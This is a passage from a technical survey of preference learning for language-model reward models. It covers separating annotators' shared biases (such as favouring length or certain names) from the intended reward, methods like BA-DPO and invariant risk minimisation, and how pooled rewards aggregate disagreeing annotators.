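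Few public datasets meet these requirements. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the judgments of different annotator pools, MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each with two judgments from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. In the PRISM dataset (unrelated to the debiasing method of the same name), each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, with no record of who gave them.

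A developer who assumes a simpler reward can compare pools that did not label the same comparisons. In the running example, the score is a linear function of accuracy and length, so a developer can estimate each pool's weights from that pool's comparisons alone. The comparison between pools then depends on the score actually being linear.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The theorem allows pools A and B to have any biases that differ by 0.8. Each of the four solutions in the table reproduces every choice probability in both pools. The last column, calculated with the formula from the first section, shows what a policy trained on the intended reward would do with β = 0.5.

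| True weight on length (w) | Pool A's bias | Pool B's bias | Effect of one more unit of length on a response's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | × 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | × 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | × 11.0 |

To choose between these rows, the designer has to assume something about the biases. Pool A's bias is 1.2 − w and pool B's is 0.4 − w, which gives the following results:

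- If one pool is unbiased, w equals that pool's total, which is 1.2 for pool A and 0.4 for pool B.
- If the biases have opposite signs, so that one pool overvalues length and the other undervalues it, w lies between 0.4 and 1.2.
- If the biases average zero, w is 0.8.
- If both pools overvalue length, w is below 0.4.
- If neither bias is larger than 0.5 in either direction, w lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

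The data can contradict a limit on the size of the biases. The two biases differ by 0.8, so at least one must be 0.4 or more in size, which rules out a limit of 0.3. But the totals fit biases of opposite signs and two positive biases equally well, and assuming one or the other leads to ranges for w that do not overlap.

Assuming the bias averages zero also requires deciding whose biases to average. If pool A has three times as many annotators as pool B and the bias averages zero across people, w is 1.0 instead of 0.8. The assumption is plausible for individual quirks that cancel out, but not for a preference for long answers that most people share.

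A developer can make this assumption without noticing by penalising large parameters, a common way to stabilise a model. Among the solutions that fit pools A and B equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared biases has w = 0.8, the same answer as a zero average. If the penalty also covers the square of w, the answer becomes 0.53. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which introduces a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, uses similar constraints. Its model forces the scores of the answers to each question to sum to zero, and applies a penalty and fixed limits to the parameters that describe each annotator. Like the Bayesian priors in the first section, such constraints can only select among the splits that the data allow.

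Simulated tests can also hide the problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) covers BARP, the ranking model from which Ferrara and colleagues took their additive bias. Its simulations drew evaluators' biases uniformly between −5 and 5, and BARP's rankings were much closer to the unbiased ranking than those of competing methods. But biases drawn this way average close to zero in a large group, so the result is weak evidence about a group whose members mostly lean the same way.

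### The same problem in economics

Economists face a similar gap when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider an internet company that asks its customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% give permission when the default is not to share, and 65% when the default is to share. The default is a frame, a feature of the situation that affects people's choices but not which outcome they prefer.

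Goldin and Reck assume that a customer's preference does not depend on the frame, that the frame a customer sees is unrelated to how they would choose, that anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option, and that making an option the default never causes anyone to reject it. Under these assumptions, 40% of customers would share under either default, 35% would decline under either, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to share.

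The choices give no information about what the remaining 25% prefer. If none of them prefer sharing, 40% of all customers prefer it, and if all of them do, 65% do. The true figure therefore lies between the two observed ones, just as w lies between the totals of two pools with opposite biases. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to 5% to 100%. A majority could then prefer one option even though a majority chose the other under both defaults.

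To get a single number, an analyst could assume that the people who follow the default have the same preferences as everyone else, which gives 53%. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many applications, for instance because people with less at stake are less likely to make the effort to opt out. In data on workplace pensions, they find that employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer joining the plan.

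They also describe a bias that their method misses. People choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and the experimenter varies which is the default. Some people take the smaller sum under both defaults because immediate money tempts them, although they would be better off waiting by their own standards. The method counts them as preferring the smaller sum. Varying the default cannot reveal the temptation, because it is present under both. To measure it, the experimenter would also have to offer choices in which both payments are in the future. Similarly, adding annotator pools helps reveal a shared bias only if the designer has grounds to think that some pool lacks it, or can say how the bias varies between pools.

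### Two ways to fix the constant

BA-DPO has to settle on some value of c in order to produce a policy. Take two responses that are identical except that one has the attribute. Let a be the extra reward that the policy's probabilities imply for the version with the attribute:

a = β[log(π(y|x)/π(ȳ|x)) − log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(ȳ|x))],

where y has the attribute and ȳ is its counterpart without it. For this pair, the log odds that annotator k picks y are a + θ_k. The judgments determine the sum but not how it divides, and Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to choose.

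By default, BA-DPO anchors to the reference model. This sets a to 0, so the policy has the same odds between y and ȳ as the reference model. In the running example, it sets w to 0 and treats all of the 1.2 and 0.4 as bias. As in the previous section, the designer is declaring that length should never count. Unlike the independence penalty, BA-DPO does not have to make the reward independent of length. If long answers are more accurate on average, the model can keep the full weight of 1.5 on accuracy, as long as it can estimate the effects of accuracy and length separately.

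This anchor comes from how the training runs; the loss doesn't enforce it. The policy starts at the reference model and the biases start at 0, and the bias parameters have a much higher learning rate, so they fit the annotators' liking for the attribute before the policy does. The result depends on these learning rates. When Ferrara and colleagues quadrupled the policy's learning rate for one small model, BA-DPO removed 72% and 55% of two planted biases, down from 93% and 84%, although the estimated bias for the first hardly changed.

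In the other experiment, they gave each of 227 real annotators a free bias parameter and left out the shared average. This version can represent exactly the same biases, but each parameter is trained on only one person's judgments, so the average bias changes more slowly. It removed 17% of the extra length that DPO had added to the policy's answers, while the version with a single common bias removed about half. Because the judgments do not determine how to separate reward from bias, details that would normally affect only the speed of training can affect what the policy learns.

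The alternative is to anchor to a target rate, such as signing half of all letters with a woman's name. If the policy now produces the attribute at rate p and the target is t, the required change in its reward is

c = β[log(t/(1−t)) − log(p/(1−p))],

provided that the odds are the same for every prompt. One of the DPO policies in their experiments signed with a woman's name 96.7% of the time, with β = 0.1. Bringing it to one half takes c = −0.34. The same adjustment to the biases, in the opposite direction, keeps the fit to every judgment unchanged.

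Ferrara and colleagues tested the target anchor on a DPO policy that had learned to prefer names associated with women and with black people, at rates of 0.96 and 0.99. They trained it further on its own answers, each under two different signatures, with a fixed offset in the loss and no annotators. The calculated offset lowered the rates only to 0.74 and 0.75 in one run. After they calibrated the offset to correct the shortfall, the rates averaged 0.50 and 0.47 over three runs.

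Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor a normative decision, because every value of c fits the judgments equally well. Deciding to treat an attribute as bias is also normative, and they recommend involving the people that decision affects. Each anchor has drawbacks. The reference model's rate depends on how that model happened to be trained, so anchoring to it preserves any bias the model already had. A target rate is easy to audit, but someone has to justify the value chosen. One half is a natural target for names, but no single length is right for every answer.

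A third option, which they leave to future work, is to fix the constant from data, using a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. But *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), which studies how to choose among imperfect sources of training labels, shows that if the trusted labels have an unknown bias of their own, they identify only the sum of the target and that bias. A trusted panel that overvalues length by 0.3 would make the estimate of w too high by 0.3, however many judgments it supplied.

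### A test with planted biases

To test BA-DPO where the right answer is known, Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset called Signed-UltraFeedback. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with quality scores from GPT-4, and added signatures to most of them, using first names typical of white women, white men, black women or black men. Some pairs had the two original responses with the same name or no name, some had the same response under two different names, and others had the two original responses with different names.

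Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, supplied four judgments per pair. They based their choices on the quality scores plus a personal bias for each of the two attributes, which averaged about 1 for both. All three classes favoured women's names to a similar degree, but one class disfavoured names associated with black people while the other two favoured them. The reference models used each kind of name about half the time.

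Ferrara and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the probability that each policy assigned to the favoured kind of name when it signed an answer.

| Model and names | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO, one common bias | BA-DPO, bias per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, women's names | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.5B, black-coded names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
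| 8B, women's names | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 8B, black-coded names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO caused, without lowering the answers' scores from a separate reward model. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to annotator groups whose choices the policy predicts badly, removed only 4% to 18%. Reweighting the groups does little against a bias that most of them have. The attribute also has to be on the developer's list. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the women's names, the smaller model's rate for the black-coded names stayed at 0.99, and BA-DPO removed only 28% of the shift in the declared attribute.

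The last two columns show that identifying the annotator behind each judgment made almost no difference to the policy. A policy has no information about who will judge its answer, so it cannot reproduce the differences between annotators. It can learn only the tendency they share, which one number is enough to represent.

The estimated individual biases were useful for describing the annotators. They had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted values. For the black-coded names, they predicted 75% of held-out votes on cross-group pairs, as many as the true biases did, while the single common bias predicted 65%. Their sizes were less accurate. The true average biases of the two most opposed classes differed by 2.96, but the estimated averages differed by only 2.12. In theory the judgments identify this difference, but the theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which a limited training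 run may not reach.

This test favours BA-DPO in two ways. The simulated annotators choose exactly as its model assumes, and anchoring to the reference model is correct by construction because the names have no value and the reference models are close to balanced. The experiment shows that the method can remove a shared bias once somebody has made the right declaration, but it does not test whether the declaration is right.

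### A test with real annotators

The second test used real annotators' judgments from MultiPref. After dropping ties, Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One response was long in 59% of judgments, and annotators preferred it in 73% of those.

DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from an average of 289 tokens (words or parts of words) to 385. BA-DPO reduced the average to 341 with one common bias and to 335 with a bias per annotator. For the larger model, DPO raised the average from 310 to 378 tokens, and the two versions of BA-DPO lowered it to 344 and 347. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length in both models.

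The remaining half may be bias that the method failed to remove, or the policy may have learned to write better answers that happen to be longer. The reference anchor equalises the odds between a response and a longer version of equal quality, but it does not stop the average length from rising if the better answers are long. Ferrara and colleagues point out that length has no natural target, so they also compare how well the policy's implied rewards predict held-out votes on pairs that differ in length with how well they predict votes on the other pairs. If the policy has learned to favour length, its implied rewards should predict votes better on the pairs that differ in length.

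This gap was 13 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger under DPO. BA-DPO reduced it to 0–2 points for the smaller model and 3–5 for the larger. A competing method with a fixed length penalty produced shorter answers, of 311 and 317 tokens, but its gap was −4 points in both models, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a reversed bias.

A policy can have a small gap and still predict votes poorly. In a related set of runs with the smaller model, DPO predicted 52% of votes on pairs of similar length and 64% on the rest. BA-DPO predicted 52% and 53%, so the gap narrowed because accuracy fell almost to chance on pairs that differed in length. If length deserves some weight, part of the lost accuracy reflected real preferences. MultiPref has no record of the intended reward, so it can't be used to measure how large that part was.

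Ferrara and colleagues then used the same judgments but declared formatting instead of length. Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, but DPO raised the frequency of Markdown in the smaller model only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. BA-DPO reduced the 7-point gap in prediction to nearly zero in the smaller model and halved a gap of the same size in the larger one.

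### Features that every annotator uses

BA-DPO needs a declared attribute. The second theorem of Ng and colleagues instead uses disagreement between annotators to find out which features to keep, whereas their first theorem relied on an observed stand-in for the spurious feature. They assume that each text has n hidden features, Z₁ to Z_n, and that annotator k gives it the score

R_k = W_k · Z + noise,

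where W_k is a list of weights. Many of the weights are exactly zero, so each annotator uses only some of the features. In the paper's illustration, the first annotator uses features 1 to 4 and the second uses features 3 to 5, so they have features 3 and 4 in common. The theorem states that the scores identify the group of features that all annotators use, up to an invertible transformation, under four assumptions:

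- The distribution of an annotator's scores for a text determines the underlying score W_k · Z, as it does with normally distributed noise.
- The texts vary enough to include n linearly independent combinations of features.
- The annotators' weights include n linearly independent lists, which requires at least as many annotators as features.
- The nonzero weights vary freely from person to person, so that no fixed combination of them is zero except by a coincidence of probability zero.

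The method fits a set of learned features, along with a list of weights for each annotator. Under the first three assumptions, any learned features that reproduce all the scores must be invertible linear mixtures of the true ones. The method also limits each annotator to no more features than they really use, and it limits the number of features that everyone uses in the same way. These limits rule out mixtures that would mix other features into the common ones.

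Suppose some annotators care only about accuracy a, while others care about both accuracy and length s. A model might learn the features a + s and s. An annotator with the score 1.5a would then need both features, because 1.5a = 1.5(a + s) − 1.5s, which exceeds the limit of one feature. The model could instead learn a and a + s. The first annotator would then need only a, and an annotator with the score 1.5a + 1.2s would still need two features, because 1.5a + 1.2s = 0.3a + 1.2(a + s). The limits permit this solution, in which the length feature is mixed with accuracy but the common feature, accuracy, is learned correctly. The fourth assumption excludes annotators who weigh accuracy and length equally, since they would need only a + s.

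A corollary adds two conditions under which the features common to all annotators are the good ones: every annotator uses every good feature, and every spurious feature has zero weight for at least one annotator. Ng and colleagues consider both conditions necessary. They note that a spurious feature used by everyone, as in the case of shared bias, would look exactly like a good one.

Pools A and B do not satisfy the conditions if length is spurious. Their total weights on length, 1.2 and 0.4, are both nonzero, so length is a common feature under the theorem and is kept. The theorem depends only on whether each weight is zero, so it does not use the difference of 0.8 that BA-DPO can identify. A third pool with a total weight of exactly zero would remove length from the common features. That would be correct if w is 0 and the pool is unbiased, but the total would also be zero if w is 0.4 and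 the pool has a bias of −0.4. The method would then discard a good feature.

A larger and more varied group of annotators also makes the second condition easier to meet and the first one harder, because the method excludes any feature that even one annotator ignores, whether it is spurious or good. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of using some spurious feature, the chance that all of 100 annotators use it is less than 1 in 30,000. But if each annotator has a 2% chance of ignoring factual accuracy, perhaps because they lack the knowledge to check it, the chance that all 100 use it is only 13%.

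Even when both conditions hold, the theorem recovers the features but not their true weights. Suppose length is a good feature with a true weight of 0.4, and every annotator uses it. A reward model trained on the recovered features would learn the weight from the annotators' choices, so training on pool A would still give length a weight of 1.2.

In practice, nobody would know in advance how many features each annotator really uses, and the limits in the proof depend on that number. With a finite sample, a weight of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from zero. The theorem also assumes that annotators give numerical scores, while most preference data contain only choices. Ng and colleagues developed their training method, CARD, for the case with an observed stand-in and ran all their experiments on that case, so they did not test this theorem empirically.

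## Whether the preference is the same in every pool

BA-DPO assumes that all annotators share the same intended reward, r*, and differ only in how strongly they favour a declared attribute. Annotators may differ in other ways. Two pools may value different things, so that no single r* describes both. Someone may have no settled preference between two responses and pick one because the task requires an answer. The same person may also judge differently after hours of distressing material. In any of these cases, a method that holds r* fixed attributes the difference to the wrong cause.

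### How much people disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which used both crowdworkers and experts, and on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair.

These rates alone do not rule out a shared reward, because under the Bradley–Terry model annotators sometimes choose the worse response by chance. If four annotators with the same reward each pick the better response 80% of the time, all four agree on only 41% of pairs. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often several per pair.

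| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

By this reading, a bias towards length cannot explain 62% of MultiPref's disputes. Mistakes in the responses are a likely source of disagreement between experts and crowdworkers, since an expert may notice one that a crowdworker misses, even though both want accurate answers. But the published disagreement rates combine all pairs of annotators, so they do not show whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more than with each other.

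Preferences between language models varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked different questions rather than judged the same answers differently.

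Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that groups disagree. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a set of safety ratings had low agreement (α = 0.24, where 1 is perfect), yet demographics predicted little of the variation. A set of politeness ratings had fairly high agreement (α = 0.44) but strong differences by race.

Some differences are hard to call bias. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, some written to express opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. In every country, most people's scores lay near the balanced position, but substantial minorities leaned towards each combination of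 values. Chance explains part of the spread, since each score averages only a few choices. Still, if one grieving user wants an answer that affirms their faith and another wants a secular one, a designer has no obvious reason to call either preference an error.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such differences without specifying them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few readable features, and estimated how each feature affects choices when length is held constant. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users liked informal language, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked it. The datasets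 also differ in their prompts and responses, so differences between annotators may not fully explain these contrasts. Within one dataset, however, giving each annotator their own weights on subjective features improved predictions of held-out choices.

Language models that serve as judges disagree less than people do. In a check on 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), models agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time or more, and with each other over 90% of the time. Whether that comes from shared skill or shared bias, a second model judge adds less variation than a second person. A model that agrees with a mixed group of people overall may also still disagree with some of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can stand in for human annotators on DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed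 within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### A test on pairs that share the attribute

The additive model predicts that all pools will choose y₁ equally often when the two responses have the same value of the declared attribute. The bias terms then cancel, so every annotator chooses y₁ with the same probability, σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)). In the running example, if one of two equally long responses is more accurate by one unit, pools A and B should both pick it 82% of the time. If pool B picks it only 73% of the time, the model is wrong. A developer can check this with about 400 judgments from each pool, which would put these two rates three standard errors apart.

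A developer who has no measure of accuracy can compare agreement within pools and between them. On a given pair, let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a member of each pool picks y₁. Two members of pool A agree with probability p_A² + (1 − p_A)², and similarly for pool B. One member of each pool agree with probability p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). Subtracting this from the average of the two within-pool rates leaves

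(p_A − p_B)².

Under the model, this difference is zero on every pair that shares the attribute. Testing this takes much more data than the direct comparison, because with rates of 82% and 73%, within-pool agreement is higher by only 0.75 percentage points. If every pair had these rates, the developer would need roughly 7,000 pairs, with two judgments from each pool, to detect this difference at two standard errors.

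A clear difference refutes the claim that pools differ only in the declared bias, but it does not show why they differ. The pools may differ in values, undeclared biases, ability to spot errors, or care. If experts pick a response 90% of the time and crowdworkers pick it 75% of the time, both may rank the responses the same way, with crowdworkers making more random mistakes. Random mistakes cannot explain a case where most of one pool prefers y₁ and most of the other prefers y₂.

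Agreement on these pairs doesn't reveal the intended weight on the attribute, because that weight cancels along with the bias. Pools A and B would agree on equally long responses whether w is 0 or 1.2. The 0.8 gap between their total weights on length could be a real difference in values, with pool B's members wanting shorter answers. An undeclared bias common to both pools would also go unnoticed.

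Few public datasets have what the test needs, namely repeated judgments of the same pair by identifiable people.

| Dataset | Suitable feature | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two experts and two crowdworkers judge every pair | Only four judgments per pair |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 people judge each of 2,582 prompts | Annotators pick the best of four responses, and countries differ in language |
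| DICES-350 | Groups defined by age, gender, race and education rate the same conversations | Safety ratings instead of choices between responses |

In the MultiPref data that Ferrara and colleagues used, about 12,700 judgments are on pairs of similar length and 22,700 are on pairs that match in their use of Markdown. But one response in a "similar" pair can have almost 1.5 times as many words as the other, so a length bias could still cause disagreement on these pairs. A stricter rule is not practical, because 99.5% of the comparisons differ in length.

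Pools can agree merely because the responses they compare never touch on what divides them. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing what they call survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and its responses differ more in the values they express.

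Movva and colleagues estimated personal weights from this dataset, and those weights are the closest published result to the test. People's choices still differed in predictable ways when length was held constant, which is evidence against a model in which length is the only declared attribute.

### What a pooled reward represents

If pools do hold different values, a reward model trained on all of them together has to combine those values. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out how it does this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's identity.

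Suppose the developer has unlimited data and compares every pair of responses equally often. Let p(a,b) be the share of annotators who choose a over b. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score of a to zero gives, apart from a small regularisation term,

Σ_b p(a,b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)), summing over all other responses b.

So the model's predicted average win rate for each response matches the observed one. Because the predicted rate rises with the score, the reward ranks responses by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by the total number of opponents they beat across all ballots.

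A reward model trained on annotators who disagree may learn a preference that none of them holds. For example, annotators might compare four replies to a bereaved user: spiritual, secular, balanced and generic. Half rank them, from best to worst, spiritual, balanced, generic, secular. The other half rank them secular, balanced, generic, spiritual. The balanced reply wins two thirds of its comparisons, the spiritual and secular replies each win half, and the generic one wins a third. The reward model therefore ranks the balanced reply first, although no annotator does. Without the generic reply, the other three would tie, so the ranking depends on which responses are in the data.

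A balanced reply may be a good compromise, but the same rule can work badly for a minority with much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 0.1 from seeing the information and the rest gain 1. Showing it has an average benefit of 0.12, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Training does recover that ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, but the grant example doesn't meet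 this condition.

They also tested the effect on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. To address this, they predict a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where people's judgments conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of this distribution reduced the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions. A wide distribution indicates that judgments conflict, but not whether the conflict comes from values or from bias.

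### Annotators without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotations express no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and expect the problem to be greatest for questions about values.

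Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where an annotator gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 57% of these inconsistent cases reflected no real attitude and 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot. One person rated a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings on pairs with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points.

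Ghafouri and colleagues find that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency may not average out as it mostly would if it were random. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may be an artefact of the scale, since somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

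Unsettled preferences can mislead the equal-attribute test in both directions. If nobody has a view on a pair, every pool splits evenly and the test passes. But if 27% of pool B's answers are coin flips and the rest follow the shared reward, pool B picks the more accurate response 73% of the time instead of 82%, the same rate as if its weight on accuracy were 1.0 instead of 1.5. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy can separate the two explanations. When one response is three units more accurate, a pool with the lower weight picks it 95% of the time, while the pool that sometimes flips a coin picks it only 86% of the time.

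Annotators can also be consistent and still answer different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the questions would not reveal this, and their choices would look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that clearer instructions would help in this case, whereas a real difference in values may call for separate reward models. The form of the task matters too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs in which ratings favoured one response and direct rankings favoured the other. The people who ranked them gave more weight to direct contrasts, such as one response being dull beside the other. But different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of the conflict may come from the annotators rather than the format.

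### Changes in the annotator's state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that strain during the work also shifts choices, and that annotators who spend long periods with distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional validation. This hypothesis still needs testing, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and the paper offers no direct evidence that preference annotators' choices have shifted in this way.

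The paper does show why such a shift would matter. If strained annotators make a share f of the judgments, and their probability of choosing a response is higher by d, the overall probability of choosing it rises by fd, however many annotators there are. With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. With β = 0.1, as in Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, the policy's odds of giving the favoured response would more than triple.

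If annotators in every pool work under the same conditions, any effect of those conditions on their choices is a shared bias that comparing pools cannot reveal. Timestamps could help, because the additive model implies that an annotator's choices on comparable pairs with the same attribute should not drift during a work shift or with exposure to disturbing prompts. The authors predict such a drift, strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness. They say that stable choices would count against their hypothesis, after accounting for topic, model version and instructions.

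### Keeping only what the pools share

A defender of the invariance assumption can reply that it allows people to disagree on some things. We can write pool e's values as r_e = r_core + d_e, where r_core is what all pools have in common and d_e is how pool e differs. The designer could then make r_core the intended reward and exclude d_e along with the biases.

There is some evidence that different pools share a core of preferences. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports about 23,000 judgments of which of two actions is preferable, ten for each scenario. Demographic groups chose actions that showed a given trait at similar rates, but most participants lived in the US or UK, and similar averages can hide disagreement about individual scenarios. Movva and colleagues found that people consistently preferred direct answers and structured formatting across seven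 datasets. The preference for formatting may be a shared bias, though, and keeping only the preferences that all pools share would not remove it.

The core also doesn't rank replies where values conflict. If it gives the spiritual and the secular reply equal scores, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, and those odds favour some values over others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 leading models, answering in English, leaned almost exclusively towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of participants' preferences. A designer who keeps only the shared core therefore leaves the reference model's existing leanings in place on contested questions, and people with different values lose the influence their comparisons would have had.

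## Prompt domains as environments

A developer can compare kinds of prompt instead of groups of people. The same annotators may judge summaries, factual answers and stories, and a feature that predicts their choices in one domain may predict them badly in another. These methods assume that the intended reward for a feature is the same in every domain, so a pattern that changes between domains cannot be part of that reward. They come from research on building predictive models that still work when conditions change.

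### Predictors that suit every environment

The older method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, while other aspects of the data vary (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*). For each set of variables, an analyst fits a separate regression in each environment and checks whether the errors have the same distribution everywhere. The number of sets doubles with every added variable, and the variables must be measured beforehand, so the method does not suit raw text.

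Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces this search with training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduce it with an example in which a target Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

X₁ = N(0, σ²), Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²), X₂ = Y + N(0, 1),

where N(m, v) is a normal variable with mean m and variance v. The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because X₂ is the less noisy guide to Y. It predicts well until something changes X₂ without changing Y. Of the three possible regressions, only the one on X₁ keeps its coefficient. Invariant causal prediction would reject even that one, because its errors have a different variance in each environment.

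IRM asks for less. Let Φ be a representation of the input, w a predictor that uses it, and R_e the average loss in environment e. The condition is that a single w minimises R_e in every environment at once. With the usual losses, this is equivalent to

E[Y_e | Φ(X_e) = h] = E[Y_e′ | Φ(X_e′) = h]

for all environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. For a reward model, X is a prompt with two responses, and Y records whether the annotator chose the first. If Φ is the gap between the two scores, pairs with the same gap must produce the same rate of choices in every environment.

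Among the representations that meet this condition, IRM looks for the one with the lowest total loss. The search is hard to carry out exactly, because every candidate requires a separate minimisation in each environment. In their practical version, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the predictor to multiplication by w = 1 and penalise every environment in which a slightly different multiplier would do better:

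Σ_e { R_e(r) + λ [∂R_e(w·r)/∂w at w = 1]² }.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative is E_e[(σ(Δ) − c)Δ], where Δ is the score gap and c is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The derivative is zero when the model's errors in the choice probabilities, weighted by the score gap, average to zero within the environment.

### When the mix of features changes

IRM suits domains in which people choose by the same rule but features occur together in different proportions. Suppose that annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1.5, and that one response in every pair is more accurate by one unit. The more accurate response also cites more sources in 90% of history pairs and 80% of health pairs, and the other response cites more in the rest. Annotators then choose the more accurate response 82% of the time in both domains, but they choose the response with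 more citations 75% of the time in history and 69% in health. A score based on accuracy therefore meets the IRM condition, unlike one based on citations.

This differs from the example with X₂, where the target causes the spurious variable. A response exists before anyone judges it, so the choice does not cause its features. A spurious feature usually helps predict the choice because it accompanies something that annotators react to and that the model measures poorly. For example, counting citations is easier than judging accuracy, which requires knowledge of the subject.

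IRM does not remove a liking for length that is the same in every domain. If annotators choose by 1.5a + 1.2s in both domains, that score predicts every choice probability correctly and meets IRM's condition, whether the 1.2 reflects preference or bias. IRM can even reject the intended reward. Suppose that the intended reward depends on accuracy alone, and that every pair differs by one unit of accuracy and one unit of length. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in 80% of history pairs and 50% of health pairs, annotators choose the more accurate response 86% of the time in history and 76% in health. A reward based on accuracy alone fails IRM's condition because no single weight on accuracy fits both rates.

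### When the rule of choice changes

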